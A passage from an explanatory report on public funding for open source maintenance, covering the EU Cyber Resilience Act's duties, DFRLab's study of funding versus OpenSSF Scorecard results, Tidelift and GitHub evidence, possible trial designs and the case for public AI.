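The strategy's description of the maintenance instrument gives no budget. OSI, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, thinks the instrument could serve as a European Sovereign Tech Fund. OSI also cites €2 billion that the Commission hopes to mobilise over seven years, but does not say how much of this would go to maintenance. The Commission will judge the instrument partly by the share of listed dependencies that receive support (European Commission, *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty*, 2026), which could reach 100% without any flaws being fixed.

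The German agency is running a pilot with partial EU funding. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November 2026, asked people to name one to three important projects and explain the difficulties those projects face. Someone could have named SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer library with one main author. But people who can name only three projects may choose famous ones, and such a fund most needs to find the components that nobody thinks about.

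The EU has also proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which has a similar name but a different purpose. Kitson (2026), in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*, reports that it would buy large stakes in technology companies to keep them in Europe. Its €50 billion is more than 140 times what campaigners want for open source maintenance.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

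The EU has also tried to make companies do more of the work. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, holds manufacturers responsible for the security of their whole product, including parts they got for free. The Act counts anyone who sells hardware or software in the EU under their own name as a manufacturer. Manufacturers must deliver products without known exploitable flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They must choose components carefully and keep a list of them. If they find a flaw in an open source component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

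Most of these duties begin in December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Any company selling an affected product in the EU would have had to report the PHP flaws of October 2026. BerriAI would probably have had to report the second LiteLLM compromise too, if it sells its enterprise version to European customers.

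The law is less strict with open source developers. Volunteers who publish code without making money from it have no duties. An "open-source software steward" is an organisation, such as a foundation, that provides lasting support for open source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop, but the authorities cannot fine them. The article that sets out these duties takes effect in December 2027. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidance on who counts as a steward and what stewards must do.

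In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single portal for the reports that several EU laws require from companies. The proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would reduce paperwork but leave manufacturers responsible for their products.

The law moves some work from maintainers to companies. It doesn't require companies to pay maintainers, but it does weaken the incentive to free ride. Suppose it makes each of the 1,000 companies in the earlier example spend $200 on checking the library. They would spend $200,000 in total, but could share one good review for $50,000. However, they might instead each send the maintainer a questionnaire, leaving the maintainer with 1,000 to answer.

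The Act allows for voluntary security attestations, in which somebody assesses an open source component and confirms that it meets the law's requirements. OSI hopes stewards can sell these. Selling them to 1,000 companies at $100 each would bring in twice the cost of the review. The Commission has promised to speed up the attestation programmes but has not explained how they would bring in money. If anyone could read an attestation for free, companies could again wait for somebody else to pay.

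Much of open AI may also fall outside the law. The retailer in the earlier example uses her e-mail model only within her own company, so she is not a manufacturer under it. The law generally does not cover services that run entirely online, which is how many companies sell access to AI models. It regulates hardware and software, so it probably does little for a dataset like LAION's.

### The Atlantic Council's comparison

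Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, tested the link between money and security more broadly in DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024). They used a program to search the 1,000 most popular packages on each of PyPI and npm for signs of six kinds of funding, including GitHub Sponsors donations, Tidelift payments and money from the fundraising platform Open Collective. They chose mostly general funding that donors had not reserved for security, because paying for an audit will fairly obviously produce one.

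They measured security with OpenSSF's Scorecard, which automatically checks a project's practices and gives it a score from 0 to 10. It looks for things like code review, a policy for reporting flaws, signed releases and the repair of known vulnerabilities. DFRLab (2024) gives these average scores:

| Funding found | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, to an individual | 5.52 | 4.31 |
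| GitHub Sponsors, to an organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| Open Collective | 6.36 | 5.42 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |

Funded packages on PyPI scored 0.41 points higher than unfunded ones, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. On npm, funding in general made no difference, though packages with money from Open Collective or with a sponsored organisation did better. Packages supported by Tidelift scored 1.38 points above unfunded ones on PyPI but only 0.04 above them on npm. If Tidelift's payments improved security by themselves, they should have helped on both registries, so the kind of project it supports probably matters a good deal.

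Average scores also rose with the number of funders. The 214 PyPI packages with one source of funding averaged 5.25, hardly better than those with none, while the 60 with two sources averaged 6.41. Perhaps one donation is usually too small to help. But a project that attracts several funders is also likely to be prominent and well organised, and might have scored well without them.

The researchers' answer to whether more money leads to better security is "kind of". They acknowledge that they looked at each package at only one point in time, so they could not tell whether the money or the good practices came first.

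The study's definition of funding is another problem. The program recorded whether a project had a source of money but not how much it received, and it did not count salaries from companies that assign developers to a project. Amazon's software for using its cloud is among the most downloaded on PyPI, and it would probably have counted as unfunded. OpenAI's tokenizer library would look unfunded for the same reason. If many packages in the unfunded group had well-paid developers, the study may have underestimated the value of money.

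### Why a good score can mislead

Scorecard checks practices that ought to reduce risk, but nobody has shown how well its scores predict attacks. It cannot detect whether a company has revoked a leaked key, and failure to revoke one was decisive in the second LiteLLM compromise. XZ Utils might even have scored higher after Jia Tan arrived. A project could also spend a grant on an audit and fix ten serious flaws without changing its score. Counting known flaws would be even more misleading, since OpenSSL's developers found many more of them after the project received extra support.

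Tidelift has more direct evidence, though it benefits from a favourable result. Its *new data showing the impact of paying maintainers* concludes that paying maintainers to improve their Scorecard results works. The company followed 26 projects for 20 months, and their scores rose while those of other projects stayed level or fell. Just over half of the maintainers were neutral about continuing the work without the payments or unlikely to do so. This is good evidence that maintainers will do a particular task if paid. But Tidelift paid them to raise the same score it used to measure success, and DFRLab notes that the comparison group was poorly defined.

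Tidelift's survey of paid and unpaid maintainers has a similar weakness. It found a 55% difference, which would mean, for example, that 62 of every 100 paid maintainers followed a security practice, compared with 40 of every 100 unpaid ones. The gap is large, but maintainers reported their own practices, and paid maintainers tend to work on larger projects. An unpaid maintainer of a tiny library may have no one else to review her changes and no need for a fuzzing system.

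In August 2025, GitHub reported that the first 71 projects in its security fund had fixed more than 1,100 flaws found by its scanner and dealt with 176 leaked passwords and keys. These figures are more direct evidence of security than a Scorecard result, since a leaked key can let an attacker in. But GitHub provided the money, training and tools together, and did not compare the projects with similar ones outside the programme. Some of the funded projects might have fixed as much if GitHub had done no more than persuade them to switch on its free scanner.

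### A more convincing test

A better test would compare projects that differ only in whether they received money. Suppose the Sovereign Tech Agency scored applications out of 100 and funded those with at least 70. A project that scored 70 should be much like one that scored 69, so if funded projects near the cutoff became more secure than unfunded ones, the money would be the most likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It fails if reviewers raise their favourites' scores above the cutoff, and it reveals little about projects that scored far above or below it.

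A funder could also draw lots among applications of similar quality, as the Swiss National Science Foundation sometimes does with research proposals. DFRLab considers a randomised trial the best method but describes it as expensive and hard to organise. It would be easier for an agency that receives many more applications than it can fund, because the agency has to reject some good projects anyway and choosing among the borderline ones by lot would add little to its costs.

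Choosing what to measure is harder, because compromises are so rare that even a large trial could miss an important effect. Suppose one project in 100 is compromised each year and funding halves the risk. A one-year trial would need about 4,700 funded projects and as many unfunded ones to have a good chance of detecting this. At the German fund's average of €380,000 per project, the grants would cost about €1.8 billion.

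Researchers could instead measure how long projects take to fix privately reported flaws, or how many old credentials still work. They could also hire auditors to spend the same number of hours on each project without knowing which ones had received money. At $12,000 per project, the likely price of Ada Logics' audits of AI software, auditing 60 funded and 60 unfunded projects would cost about $1.4 million, and funders would have to accept that the results might be embarrassing.

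### Public money for open AI

Tan and colleagues make a much broader case for public funding. They argue that open weights are of little use to people who cannot afford to run or adapt them, so governments should help pay for computing power, further training and deployment. They call this public AI. Private companies now supply the most popular open models and can stop releasing them or tighten their licences. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, also from a nonprofit.

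One objection is that private companies already offer good models cheaply, and a government might do better to regulate them than to compete with them. Tan and colleagues reply that cheap access today does not guarantee access later, and that regulation can prevent harm without giving anyone a model to use. Another objection is that public projects can be slow and wasteful, or fall under the influence of the companies they pay. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point to successful public efforts such as GPS and the physics laboratory CERN.

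Their argument is stronger for access than for security. A government that trained a model on web data would face the same risk of data poisoning as a company. But it could require developers to publish the data, as the EU-backed OpenEuroLLM project plans to do. Users who suspected a backdoor could then search the data.

Training a model is also an expensive way to support shared infrastructure. OpenEuroLLM costs €38 million, of which the EU pays €20 million. The full amount would fund about 100 projects at the Sovereign Tech Agency's average. The *Foreword* (2026) to Invest in Open Infrastructure's annual report on shared systems for research describes a general preference among funders for new development over the running costs of existing systems. A similar preference in AI would favour new models over the libraries and registries they depend on, and a new model is easier for a minister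 to publicise than a second maintainer for a tokenizer library.

Public funding also depends on politics. The Python Software Foundation turned down a US grant because of the conditions attached. The European Commission wants to reduce dependence on foreign technology, so it could favour new European alternatives over PyPI, even though European developers rely on PyPI now. However, the pilot accepts suggestions for projects developed anywhere in the world, provided they are relevant to EU countries.

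Invest in Open Infrastructure also warns that universities have been cutting memberships worth $5,000 or $10,000 a year, each without knowing what the others were doing, and that experienced grant officers have left. A European fund backed by several countries would depend less on any one country's election, though those countries might take longer to agree on what to support.

Mixing public and private money would spread the risk further. A maintainer paid equally by a government, a company and a foundation would lose a third of her income if one withdrew, but she could keep working while she looked for a replacement.
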